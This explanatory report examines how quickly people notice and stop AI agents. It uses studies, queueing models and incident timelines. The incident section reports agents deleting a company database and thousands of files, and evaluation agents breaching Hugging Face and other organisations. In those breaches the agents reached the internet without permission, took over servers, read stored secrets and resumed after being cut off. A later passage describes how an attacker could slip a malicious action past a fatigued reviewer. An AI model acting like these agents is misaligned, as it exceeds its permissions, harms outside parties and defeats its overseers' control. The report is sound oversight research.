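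More time to review an approval prompt would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, including confirmed incidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information, with some reports in both categories. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code, so a user could study the prompt for a minute without learning what the command would do.

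In the reports of incidents and attacks that showed when the user noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent still didn't know. The 83 percent figure is partly a selection effect, since people can't report a loss they haven't discovered. Most of the cases where the user still didn't know came from security researchers. Users who notice harm immediately may still be unable to undo it. In 40 percent of the cases where the outcome was clear, the user could not fully undo the damage.

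### Do people agree on when to interrupt?

Researchers have to decide when an interruption was due before they can measure how late it was. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three trained annotators to do this for one run, in which an agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy program. The annotators followed the same instructions but worked separately. They marked each action at which they thought someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or explain what it was unsure about.

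The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how much the annotators disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. The values were 0.2738 and 0.2874, which gives an alpha of 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

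This makes lateness hard to define. Two annotators marked the agent's first action, numbered 0, and a different pair marked actions 33, 42 and 44. A user who stopped the agent at action 44 could be on time, 11 actions late or 44 actions late, depending on which mark is the starting point. For problems that develop gradually, researchers could report override latency from several plausible starting points.

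The agent in this run struggled for a while but eventually fixed the bug, so there was no single disastrous action to spot. People would probably agree more about an agent that began deleting the wrong files. Alpha also counts marks on neighbouring actions as disagreement, even if both annotators noticed the same problem. The result is a reason to be cautious about the method, but it comes from only three annotators and one run, so the exact figure could be very different with other annotators or runs.

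The instructions were also hard to follow. One annotator initially marked 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because they were labelling what the agent was doing at each step. Modgil discarded that attempt and explained that interruptions should be rare.

A later version of the paper includes an erratum about a different result. Modgil had used software to estimate how frustrated a person would be in the agent's position. The estimate rose to its maximum and stayed there, but the software had no way to register recovery, and the feature that should have reduced frustration over time never ran. Modgil had taken the sustained maximum as evidence that agents don't recover from setbacks. The annotators did not use this software, so the erratum does not affect their results.

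### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet still have to take over when the machines fail. A developer who no longer writes much code may become worse at recognising bad code, and a beginner may never learn to recognise it.

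Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors face more material than they can read, and that routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgements. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, and agents trained on those approvals produce more of them. People would then have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence is stronger for loss of attention than for loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, and others who describe reviewing agents' work as stultifying. Vigilance research also gives good reason to expect attention to fade. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting effects on ability comes mostly from studies of other uses of AI. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This doesn't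 show that they would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine only evaluate results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. That makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it well.

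Claude Code users interrupt nearly twice as often once they have experience, which suggests they haven't simply stopped watching. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were also less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review, so some careful habits seem to carry over from reviewing code to approving actions.

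This doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because a developer could interrupt often for obvious problems while getting worse at spotting subtle ones. Experienced users also chose to keep using the agent, and they may have been better supervisors from the start.

### Timing a stop

Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known mistakes into an agent's output to check whether supervisors catch them. Researchers could also use these mistakes to measure response times directly, by recording when each mistake first appears on the screen, when the person presses stop and when the agent stops. Because the researchers would choose the mistakes, they would not need annotators to agree on when the problem began.

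Researchers could test whether supervising agents makes people slower or less accurate by repeating the test with the same people over several months and comparing them with developers who still write most of their own code. As in driving experiments, the mistakes would have to be unexpected, and the results would have to include people who never responded. The researchers would also have to record interruptions when nothing was wrong, because a supervisor who stopped the agent every ten seconds would otherwise appear to perform best.

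## How quickly do AI agent incidents unfold, and when are they discovered?

In 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted a company's database in nine seconds, and another deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Other agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and the company running them took months to find out.

In each incident, the time from the agent's first harmful action to the harm limits how long anyone had to step in. A separate duration, the discovery delay, runs from the start of the incident until a responsible person learns of it.

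Most of the published times come from the people involved. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a detailed timeline of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records of the attack. For the other cases in the table, only one party has vouched for the times.

| Incident | First harmful action to harm | Discovery delay | Whose account |
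|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, 24 April | 9 seconds | No time given | The founder alone |
| A developer's project files, reported 25 September | 103 seconds | No time given | The developer alone, in a post since deleted |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 3 minutes to the first leak, 44 hours to the copying of source code | Hugging Face: at most 2.4 days. OpenAI: 8.3 days to an alert, about 9 to seeing the connection | OpenAI for exact times, with Hugging Face and METR agreeing on the dates. OpenAI alone for its own discovery |
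| Breaches in Anthropic's evaluations, earliest in April | No time given | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic alone |
| A further Anthropic breach, January | No time given | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic alone |

### Damage within seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect a car. The disruption lasted for hours, according to Techzine, and the most recent restore point was months old.

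The useful time to intervene was probably before the nine seconds began, while the agent was still deciding what to do. An attentive person can press a stop button within nine seconds, but the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, so stopping the agent after it had sent the call might not have stopped the deletion.

An AI coding agent deleted 48,218 files at an average of 468 per second, according to a Reddit post reported in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. If the rate was steady, stopping the agent after ten seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the file history was unrecoverable, but it relies on TechRadar, so both articles depend on one developer's account.

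### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's systems returned confidential data to them. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after the upload and copied its source code after 44 hours. A response within a day would have been too late to prevent the first leak but early enough to protect the code.

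Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so Hugging Face must have noticed the intrusion within 2.4 days of the first leak.

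It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had done so "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday if the attack ended on the Monday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had given the alerts a high enough priority. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

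OpenAI took longer to find out what its agents had done. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but this concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff found evidence of a connection with Hugging Face the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also dates the start of the attack to 11 July, and reports that it wound down on the 12th as many agents' runs ended. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the discovery dates come from OpenAI's own account.

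OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. The override latency depends on which sign it is measured from, so the table gives the time from each one to 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs.

| Possible starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|
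| About 26 May: a team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | 54 days |
| 27 June: an alert leads responders to the agents, but they decide the run can continue | 22 days |
| 5 July: responders find that agents have taken over an internal server | 14 days |
| 11 July: Hugging Face's data first leaks | 8.5 days |
| 19 July: an alert about OpenAI's own systems | 5.6 hours |

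The first two rows mostly reflect how people decided to respond. They had noticed something wrong by 27 June, and a faster alert would not have helped if they had made the same decision. In hindsight, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response, but in June the responders did not know that an attack on another company would follow.

On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents were back on the public internet. OpenAI's response looks quick if measured only to 5 July, but it did not prevent the attack.

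The agents could continue for more than five hours after the alert on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and about an hour and a quarter later they gained control of an underlying machine. OpenAI shut down the last identified version of the research model family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Breaches that nobody was looking for

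OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own security evaluations two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found all three breaches by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the breach.

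The discovery delay of 12 to 16 weeks is therefore a poor measure of how hard the earliest breaches were to spot. Anthropic found them within about a day of starting to look. If OpenAI had made its announcement a month later, the delay might well have been a month longer.

In one of the three incidents, the agent published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before the registry's automatic security checks removed it. In another, the model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. A short incident can therefore cause harm and end long before any responsible person discovers it.

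Anthropic's first review also missed a breach from January. According to SecurityWeek, the review had left out a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The search could find only incidents that were in those transcripts and that its methods could identify.

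### Why there is no typical time

Averaging these cases would reveal very little about how quickly people catch agents' mistakes because incidents, like crashes, usually enter the public record when somebody has failed to prevent the harm. A developer who stops an agent just before it deletes a folder has no loss to report and probably won't report the near miss.

Minor losses can be almost as hard to find. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes losing 700 GB of data and realising what was happening only when error messages appeared. Another user replied with relief at having lost just one small folder, an incident that journalists would be unlikely to report.

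Fast incidents also make better headlines. The articles about PocketOS and the 48,218 files both give the number of seconds in their titles. By contrast, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on a Google support forum, quotes an agent saying that a deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Nobody has verified this account, and an agent's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong. But if slow deletions mostly end up on support forums while fast ones reach the news, readers will overestimate how quickly agents usually cause harm.

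### Incidents that nobody has discovered yet

The public record also makes discovery delays look too short, because it doesn't yet include the incidents that take longest to discover. Suppose two incidents begin in the middle of every month for a year, and people discover one after one month and the other after nine. The true average delay is five months, but a record compiled at the end of the year would include 11 of the incidents discovered after one month and only three of those discovered after nine, for an average of about 2.7 months.

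| | Incidents | Known at the end of the year | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered after 1 month | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Discovered after 9 months | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Average delay | 5 months | 2.7 months | 8.2 months |

By the end of December, people know about 11 of the quickly discovered incidents, all but the one that began that month. They know about only three of the others, which began in January, February and March. The average time to discovery for these 14 incidents is (11 × 1 + 3 × 9) ÷ 14, or 2.7 months, little more than half the true average.

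The error grows if incidents are becoming more common. With one pair in January, two in February and so on up to twelve in December, the known average falls to 1.7 months, although the true average is still 5. This happens because recent incidents make up more of the total, and only the quickly discovered ones are known so far.

One way to correct this is to count only incidents that people have had enough time to discover. In the first version of the example, all six incidents from January to March have been discovered by December, with an average delay of 5 months. But researchers would have to know that nine months was long enough to wait, and they would learn nothing about incidents that began later in the year. They would also still miss any incident that nobody ever discovers.

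Anthropic's breaches show the same effect on a small scale. At the end of July, the longest known discovery delay was at most about 16 weeks, but the breach found in August had gone unnoticed for at least six months. As of early October 2026, an incident that began in June can have a known discovery delay of at most about four months, however long such incidents usually stay hidden.

### What an incident report should record

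Researchers could measure these delays much better if incident reports included six things:

1. when the harmful activity started
2. when a person who was looking could first have seen a sign of it
3. when a person first noticed
4. when someone decided whether to intervene
5. when the intervention took effect, and whether it lasted
6. how many comparable events people caught in time

The discovery delay is the time from the first item to the third, if the person who noticed was responsible for the agent. Override latency is the time from the second item to the fifth. The steps in between can show what caused a delay. If a long time passed between the sign and the first notice, monitoring needs to improve. A long gap between notice and decision may mean that staff didn't know who had the authority to stop the agent.

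OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. It doesn't include when someone first read the alert or decided to act, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay came from noticing the alert, investigating it or carrying out the decision. Interviews with staff could fill this gap. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to conduct such interviews as well as read complete transcripts.

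The start date needs particular care because incident databases often organise entries by the date of news coverage. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but describes events between April and July. A researcher who used 1 September as the start date would conclude that Anthropic discovered the breaches more than a month before they happened.

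A report that describes early signs should also include how often similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Letting the run continue after the alert of 27 June is easier to understand if that alert was one of hundreds that month than if it was the only one.

The sixth item is the hardest to collect. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. This rate shows how rare the breaches were, but the other runs are not cases that a person caught in time. To count such cases, companies could start with records of when users interrupt their agents and work out which interruptions prevented harm.

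## How should a window for overriding an AI agent be set?

Engineers can set an override window for an AI agent by working backwards from the last moment when stopping it would still prevent harm. They subtract the delay before an alert and the delay before a stop takes effect, and the supervisor gets the remaining time. If people need longer than that, engineers have to change how the agent works.

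### Borrowing values from the road

No published proposal appears to derive an override window for AI agents from driving data. Dong and colleagues' list of response windows comes closest, but it covers how quickly agents react rather than how long their human supervisors need.

One reason to base the window on drivers' response times is that the road data are much better. The three roadside studies of unsuspecting drivers timed about 3,000 people and report percentiles, so a designer can choose a window long enough for a given share of people. Nobody has published comparable times for stopping an agent after a visible mistake. Drivers and agents' supervisors also go through the same stages of noticing, deciding and acting, and both can lose concentration. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that an automated drive can turn fatal within seconds, while a supervisor who has mentally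 tuned out can easily take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road. There is no obvious reason why someone supervising an agent from a desk would recover faster.

The main objection is that braking is a practised movement, while judging an agent's action usually means reading and thinking. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes control of a continuous process from decisions about individual cases. Someone parking a car by hand checks and corrects its course every 100 to 500 milliseconds, whereas a person reviewing an AI system's order for warehouse stock has to judge whether the quantity and timing suit the situation. A person who reads four words a second can read ten words of a plan in the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for a driver to react.

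A driver sits at the controls of one car, whereas an agent's supervisor may be away or watching several agents at once. Braking is also usually a safe response to a hazard ahead, but stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause damage.

Drivers' response times are therefore useful only as a minimum. Surprised drivers take 1.0 to 1.5 seconds on average to begin a response they have made thousands of times, so a one-second window is too short for a person to control an agent. A ten-second window exceeds that minimum but could still be far too short for someone who has to read a plan. The methods of road research apply to agents better than its numbers do, especially designing for a high percentile of response times and counting people who never respond.

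### Working backwards from the harm

The calculation is simple:

response window = *T* − *D* − *S*

*T* is the time available, *D* is the delay before the supervisor receives an alert, and *S* is the time a stop takes to work. Suppose an agent publishes a faulty software update that customers' computers start installing ten minutes later. The fault is visible in a log immediately, but the monitoring tool takes two minutes to raise an alert, and withdrawing the update takes one minute. That leaves the supervisor seven minutes to see the alert and decide.

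*T* is easy to overestimate. If nobody can undo an action, the time to override it ends when the agent sends the command, as in the nine-second database deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

*S* can be long even when the response is automated. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that responds to agents' mistakes automatically. Checking whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containing it and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent had been running. Engineers should time the alert, the person's response and the stop together where they can, because all three may be slower at the same time, such as on a Sunday night.

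The window should cover a percentile of human response times that depends on how often faults occur and how much harm a late response does. Suppose drills show that 90 percent of staff decide within the seven minutes. With 20 faulty updates a year, about two would reach customers before being withdrawn. To cut that to one every ten years, the window would have to cover 99.5 percent of responses. The company would need 598 successful drills in a row to show this with 95 percent confidence. Few companies could run that many, so a very high percentile is usually a guess about the slowest people, and it makes more sense to ensure that a missed deadline does little harm.

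The right window depends on what happens if nobody answers. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a system that treats a time-out as a refusal and lets the agent continue other work while an action is on hold. Refusal is a sensible default for payments and deletions, but a poor one for a security agent trying to disconnect a computer while an intruder is copying data from it. Stopping halfway through a database change may also be worse than finishing it. Engineers therefore need to choose a default for each kind of action before the agent starts work.

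A separate, earlier deadline for acknowledging the alert would also help. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* found that drivers had to begin taking over within a few seconds to succeed, even when the window was longer. If agents' supervisors behave similarly, someone who hasn't acknowledged an alert after a minute probably won't make good use of the remaining six minutes, and the alert should go to a colleague.

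### When the time available is too short

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the person needs longer, he argues, a company can authorise the agent in advance to act within limits or choose not to automate the action. Engineers can also redesign the action to allow more time. Each option has drawbacks, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using.

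At an approval gate, the agent waits for as long as the person needs. This leaves the agent idle and takes up the person's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends choosing the points for human decisions by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests tracking which planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval, so that the agent can continue with the rest. This reduces idle time, but the person still has to read the same number of requests.

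With a delay, an action goes ahead after a set time unless someone cancels it, so the delay only helps if someone checks the pending actions. For example, an agent's e-mails could wait in an outbox for ten minutes. If one e-mail in 1,000 is wrong, the other 999 are held up for a total of about 166 hours to give someone a chance to catch it.

Making an action reversible gives people more time to notice a problem. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough data before every destructive action to restore the previous state, but acknowledges that this can't recall an e-mail or reverse changes in someone else's system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because cancelling a command doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

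In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo, and put 21.5 percent in the irreversible class. The share is 57 percent without the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with 75 but rated 67 as harder to undo, so the true share may be higher.

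Even a successful undo can do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what another person had added since. A more careful method undid the agent's edit and kept the other person's work if the two were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. Making edits reversible also did little to reduce requests for human approval. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs, they found that their approval gate would have made 1,904 requests. Saving copies of files first, so that edits could be undone, would have removed only one of them.

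A rate limit reduces the damage an agent can do before someone responds. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files averaged 468 a second, so it would have deleted about 14,000 before a person who needed 30 seconds could stop it. With a limit of ten files a second, the loss would have been 300. But a legitimate deletion of 48,218 files would then take 80 minutes instead of 103 seconds. A rate limit also doesn't help when one command deletes everything.

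An automatic stop is the only option that can work within milliseconds. A person decides in advance which conditions should trigger it, such as a deletion outside the project folder. False alarms delay legitimate work, and the stop misses any harm that its rules don't describe. Herrmann recommends interventions that pause a process and let it resume, which would make false alarms less disruptive. In Ghanem's scheme, agents may take reversible actions at full speed within set limits, and people audit a sample afterwards. Other actions wait for approval, and the agent may not take any that can't wait.

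### Review queues

An approval gate protects people only if somebody reaches the request in time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to calculate the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random.

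Suppose one reviewer takes 20 seconds per request on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, so *c* is 1. The reviewer can handle at most 180 requests an hour. At 120 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time and *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is 2. Requests wait 40 seconds on average, so a decision takes an average of 60 seconds including the review. At 170 requests an hour, *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is 17, the average wait is 340 seconds, and a decision takes an average of 360 seconds. A 42 percent increase in requests therefore makes the average decision take six times as long.

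The percentiles in the table also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the reviewer takes requests in order.

| Requests per hour | Time reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 30 s | 1.5 min |
| 120 | 67% | 1 min | 3 min |
| 150 | 83% | 2 min | 6 min |
| 170 | 94% | 6 min | 18 min |
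| 175 | 97% | 12 min | 36 min |

At 180 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average. The reviewer needs some idle time to catch up after several requests arrive together or one takes unusually long. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) found the same steep growth in a simulation of a team with two code reviewers.

Consistent review times reduce delays. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average time from request to decision at 170 requests an hour would fall from six minutes to just over three. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would instead cut it to 26 seconds. Real delays may be longer than these estimates because many agents can run into the same problem at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

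### Why more requests can lower safety

Routine requests delay the important ones. If the faulty update from the earlier example went into this queue, the reviewer would miss the seven-minute window less than 0.1 percent of the time at 120 requests an hour, but 31 percent of the time at 170.

A long queue also encourages people to hurry. If the reviewer in the example cut the average review from 20 seconds to 10, a decision at 170 requests an hour would take 19 seconds instead of six minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo describe what this costs in missed errors:

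*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)*e*^(−*κr*)

*p*(*r*) is the probability that a reviewer misses an error after checking for time *r*. It starts at *p*₀ with no checking and falls towards *p*∞, the share of errors that review never catches. The reviewer's skill, *κ*, determines how quickly *p*(*r*) falls. If *p*₀ is 50 percent, *p*∞ is 5 percent and *κ* is 0.1 per second, a 10-second check misses 22 percent of errors and a 20-second check misses 11 percent.

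Bartolucci and Vivo show that hurrying can be rational, because every extra second spent on one request delays all the requests behind it. As the queue grows, the best strategy in their model is to let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time even on risky work. Some missed errors then return as repairs, which makes the queue longer.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20 percent. When an automated guard sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions reduced that share to 42 percent, including some dangerous actions the guard itself had allowed.

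This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a human study. The 64 percent figure shouldn't be expected in practice, because about two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, while real agents' actions are mostly routine. But the simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. When the guard sent the reviewer 88 percent of routine actions, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones got through 40 percent of the time. When it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until about 100 harmless actions came first.

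### A model of when to take back control

A supervisor can also take control before any single action requires it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for a long project in which either a person directs the work with AI assistance or an AI agent works alone. The person chooses what to do next, how carefully to check the AI's work, and how urgently to hand over or take back control.

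These choices depend on the time, the project's quality, who is in control and the history of errors. The central assumption is that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead to another mistake. For one type of error, the expected rate at time *t* is:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

*μ* is the background rate and *tᵢ* are the times of past errors. Each past error raises the rate by *φ*, which shrinks as time passes. The full model has two types of error, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other. The supervisor tries to maximise the project's quality and progress, minus penalties for running it, checking it, handing over control and unstable results.

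Yan and colleagues trained a program in a simulation to decide whether the AI or a person should be in control. It scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. In projects that began with the AI in control, the person was in control for 0.9 percent of the time when each error had half its usual effect on later errors, 46.4 percent when it had the usual effect, and 73.6 percent when it had one and a half times that effect. The share also depended on the cost of human time, falling from 76.0 to 13.7 percent as that cost rose from 25 percent below the baseline to 25 percent above.

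Real records give some support to the idea that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues tested their predictions on 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, and the predictions improved when they accounted for past errors. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the labels are provisional. The analysis also doesn't show that a person who takes over can break up a cluster, which the simulation assumes.

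The model can't be used to set the length of an override window. It assumes that the supervisor learns of every error promptly, with detection delays left to future work. It also has no emergency stop, because the supervisor controls only the average rate of takeovers, not when each one happens. At an average of one takeover a minute, the chance of a takeover within nine seconds is 14 percent. The model does support watching an agent more closely after several errors in quick succession and less closely after a quiet period.

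### Automated supervisors

Another AI model can check an agent's actions much faster than a person can, but it raises false alarms. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five AI supervisors on 87 recorded runs of simulated office work. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run. Without intervention, 62 of the runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded, and the supervisors weren't told which runs were which.

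Canale and Soulis measured the effect of an intervention by restoring the state before it and letting the agent continue several times, both with the replacement and with its original action. On the failing runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. They also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, but these false alarms did little harm because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

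False alarms are a bigger problem if a person has to review each one. Suppose one run in 100 is heading for failure and the supervisor catches every such run. The person would then receive about four false alarms for every real one at the lowest false-alarm rate in the test, 4 percent, and about 32 at the highest, 32 percent. The true rates are uncertain because 25 runs is a small sample. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, since the test kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself.

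*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) varied the false-alarm rate of a supervisor for coding agents. Occasional false alarms did little harm, but a rate of one in two removed most of the supervisor's benefit. Even then, the agents completed at least as much work as they did without a supervisor.

Companies also shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models in *ReplayRCA* at repairing a run it knew had failed, but it was the weakest of the five live supervisors. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

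### Planted faults and unannounced drills

Companies can measure override latency by planting faults in an agent's work and timing how long people take to override it. They can test the rest of the process with unannounced drills, in which someone triggers a realistic alert at a random time, including nights and weekends, and records how long it takes to stop a copy of the agent. Ghanem recommends logging this time, along with the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, the length of the review queue, and how review times compare with the override window.

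The tester chooses each event before anyone knows how the supervisor will respond, so events are not selected by their outcome. The record includes quick rescues, slow ones and complete failures, whereas incident reports mostly contain failures.

The test should also include work without planted faults, to measure how often people intervene for no reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 control changes to test the checks on AI-written code. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. The pipeline's reviewer rejected 46 of them, 44 for the right reason. A latency test should also record why people intervene, or it will count stopping the agent over an unrelated worry as a fast response to the fault. Most of the objections to the control changes identified real weaknesses, so apparent false alarms may also be worth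 checking.

Test subjects may also notice that a fault was planted. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) planted errors in the instructions for an AI coding agent without telling it to expect any, and changed nearby text that would have contradicted them. Tests of human supervisors need the same care, since people will quickly spot a fault that looks artificial.

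Even a careful test makes supervisors see faults more often. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 actions and the tester plants ten more, supervisors see faults 11 times as often. This may keep them alert, which Ghanem counts as a benefit, but the measured latency applies only while the tester keeps planting faults. Staff may also learn what drills look like and mistake real alerts for them. Ghanem warns that an attacker who learns which faults are planted could work around the tests, so he recommends keeping the planted faults confidential and changing them regularly.

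Planted faults are also limited to what the tester can imagine. Ghanem suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own faults by the miss rate on faults from elsewhere. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of the agent's own faults and 10 percent of the others has a ratio of 3, so a test with planted faults would make that reviewer look much better than they are. An AI supervisor that learned from the same data as the agent is especially likely to have a high ratio. To calculate the ratio, a company needs to find the faults its reviewers missed, for example by having independent experts examine a random sample of approved work in detail.
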